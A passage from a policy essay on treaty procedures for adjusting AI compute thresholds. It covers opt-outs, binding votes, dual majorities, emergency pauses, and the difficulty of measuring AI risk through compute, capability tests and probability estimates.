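One state then opts out and accepts a risk of 1 in 1,000. The total becomes 9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00109, about eleven times as high as before. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 92. Even if the other nine stopped all frontier development, the total would fall only to 0.001.

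Without a treaty, the total risk would be about 1 in 100 if all ten states ran a risk of 1 in 1,000. That is about nine times the total risk under a treaty with one opt-out, so allowing the opt-out could be worthwhile if it persuades the other nine states to join.

Simple addition can also be wrong in several ways:

- The risks may share a cause, such as a flaw in a training method that every developer uses. If the flaw would strike all ten at once or none of them, the original total is only 1 in 100,000, and the opt-out raises it a hundredfold.
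- A departure may change what the others do. If they relax their own rules to keep up, the total rises by more than a factor of eleven. If the state that opted out shares better defences, the total may rise by less.
- The states may not contribute equally. If risk were proportional to computing power and Party A's part of the risk rose a hundredfold, the total would rise about 72-fold.
- The harm may stay inside one country. Adding national risks together then says little about the danger to anyone else.

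A binding vote avoids the drawbacks of an opt-out only if the outvoted state stays in the treaty and complies. Party A could leave after losing a vote under the 1990 rule, and the treaty would then no longer cover its 72 percent of the computing power. Under tacit acceptance, Party A would probably stay and keep the 10^26 threshold. So the binding vote could leave the world less safe than the opt-out, although it looks stricter.

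Whether a binding vote or an opt-out leaves less risk depends on how Party A would react. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its activities pose 1 unit of risk under the new threshold, 3 under the old one and 10 outside the treaty. An opt-out keeps Party A under the old threshold, so the risk is 3 units. If Party A complies with a binding vote with probability *q* and otherwise leaves, the expected risk is *q* + 10(1 − *q*), which is below 3 only if *q* is greater than 7/9, or about 78 percent. A state that is merely reluctant might be that likely to comply, but one that regards AI as central to its military power might not.

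### Combined designs

No single procedure makes the change quickly, covers Party A and also gives it a reason to stay. Five additions could help, and negotiators could combine several of them.

The parties could agree in advance on a range within which a vote binds everyone. For example, a vote could set any threshold from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, while anything lower would require ratification. Party A could object that its legislature would in effect be approving 10^24 before anyone had shown a need for it. Supporters could reply that the legislature would at least know the strictest possible result and could write the same range into domestic law when it ratified. That would help close the gap exposed by the American methyl bromide case, though the constitutional question would remain.

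The main safety problem is that the range would run out. If efficiency tripled each year, the parties would have to lower the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 in a little over four years to keep it equally strict. If efficiency rose tenfold each year, they would have to do so in two years. They could choose a wider range, which would be harder to ratify, or schedule a conference to extend the range well before they reached the bottom.

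Requiring majorities in two groups would keep 50 countries with little to lose from outvoting the developer states. Party A would probably still complain that it has 72 percent of the computing power but only one of the ten votes in its group. The best answer is that the other developer states would face similar losses, so a cut that most of them support is unlikely to be meant to harm the industry. Safety advocates would object that five of the ten developer states could block an urgent cut. That is a real drawback, but those states could probably defeat the cut anyway by refusing to carry it out.

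Group membership would need a clear test, such as whether a party's companies had trained a model above the threshold in the past three years. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would then enlarge the developer group, because a country could qualify with a much smaller cluster. A government might subsidise one large training run to get a vote in the developer group. The parties could prevent this by fixing the groups for several years at a time.

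Opt-outs would be less dangerous if parties that used them still had to apply fixed minimum controls, as under the 1971 drug convention. Party A could keep the 10^26 threshold but would have to report every run above 10^25, protect its models from theft and admit inspectors. When it joined, it would have accepted these controls, including those that apply below 10^26, and no later vote could tighten them. If it feared that inspectors might steal secrets, the parties could restrict what inspectors may copy or take away.

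Critics more worried about safety would answer that reporting and inspection aren't enough, so the floor should also limit the risk itself. In the ten-state example, if the floor held the state that opted out to a risk of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk would be 0.00019, about twice the original instead of eleven times.

Other parties could make an opt-out more expensive for Party A by refusing to recognise its licences and keeping its unlicensed models off their markets, much as ports can disregard an objecting state's ship certificates. Such penalties could undermine the right to object, but they would be more defensible if the treaty listed them from the start, applied them to every party and confined them to the models in question. They would then protect the other parties' markets while leaving Party A free to use the models at home.

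The safety objection is that trade penalties may not change Party A's behavior at all, since it has a large market and most of the chips. But it may depend on other countries for new ones. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint, notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that it relies on mirrors from one German company. Almost all leading AI chips come from a single Taiwanese manufacturer. This leverage would work slowly, because the chips Party A already has would keep running. If Party A were the United States, it could retaliate by withholding Nvidia chips, which account for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Smuggling would weaken any restriction, as the estimates for China suggest.

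Temporary emergency tightening reduces the problem of delay. Even if efficiency triples each year, it rises by only about 9 percent in 30 days, so an emergency cut would keep nearly all its effect while the parties considered it. Party A would object most strongly that one official could stop a very expensive project on weak evidence, then issue a new order whenever the old one lapsed. The treaty could address this by forbidding a second order on the same grounds without a vote, and by requiring the developer only to pause.

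The main objection from the other side is that a month may be too short to investigate a complex model. A longer order would help, but each extra week makes it more like a permanent limit that nobody voted for. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies use powerful new models to develop their successors. An order could last about as long and end earlier if the investigators found no danger.

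These parts can be combined if each applies to a different kind of change. In the example, the cut to 10^25 lies inside the agreed range, so a vote with both majorities would bind Party A. A later cut to 10^23 would lie outside the range, and Party A could decline it but would have to respect the floor and accept limited trade penalties. If a model showed an unexpected danger in the meantime, an emergency order could apply at once. Party A would still have to agree to all of this in advance, and it could benefit from the other 59 parties' restraint without joining. Joining would appeal to Party A only if it feared what its competitors might build or needed something that the others could withhold from non-parties.

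### Is the risk measurable enough?

All of these procedures need some evidence that a limit should change. Ozone negotiators had atmospheric measurements and a common unit of harm, but AI has no equivalent.

Computation is the easiest quantity to check. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Training a model well beyond the current frontier would be hard to hide because it would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months. A run of 10^25 FLOP would be much easier to hide because it could be done with about 3,200 H100s. But an inspector can't determine how dangerous a model is just from the amount of computation used to train it.

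Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they are getting harder to design. The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The models did well on tasks that a computer can check but worse on those requiring judgement. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A treaty body that looked only at coding tests could therefore overestimate what a model can do in the real world.

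Scholefield and colleagues cite Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could do the work with a model's help. Such trials take time, so they suit a planned adjustment better than an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that current evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

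The companies hold much of the best evidence. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, but the company could censor confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR thought most useful. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal, according to Infobae. Party A would probably not accept a binding cut on those terms, and its rivals would be equally suspicious if Party A's companies chose what to disclose. Inspectors could show the full data to experts from several governments under secrecy rules, though each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

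On 30 November 2026 OpenAI suggested that developers limit how far AI may surpass human abilities until they have adequate safeguards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it depends on the text used, and a model that predicts text well is not necessarily dangerous. Countries would need to agree on a secret set of test texts and on how the scores relate to real abilities.

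A limit on the probability of catastrophe is the hardest to test. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000, investigators would need about 300,000 years of operation without a catastrophe. Running many copies for a short time wouldn't solve this, because the copies share the same flaws and a new AI system may behave differently from its predecessor. Regulators would have to rely on models of how a disaster could happen, and experts disagree about those far more than about a FLOP count.

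Some procedures need better evidence than others, however. A false alarm does much less harm if the order lapses after 30 days than if reversing it takes another two-thirds vote, so surprising test results might justify a temporary pause but not a permanent cut. Nearly every estimate of the yearly rate of efficiency gains is at least 2, so the rate is probably known well enough to justify lowering the threshold regularly, but not well enough to settle by how much. A binding vote on the probability of catastrophe would mostly be a vote on whose model of the risk to believe, and an outvoted state would have good reason to dispute the result.
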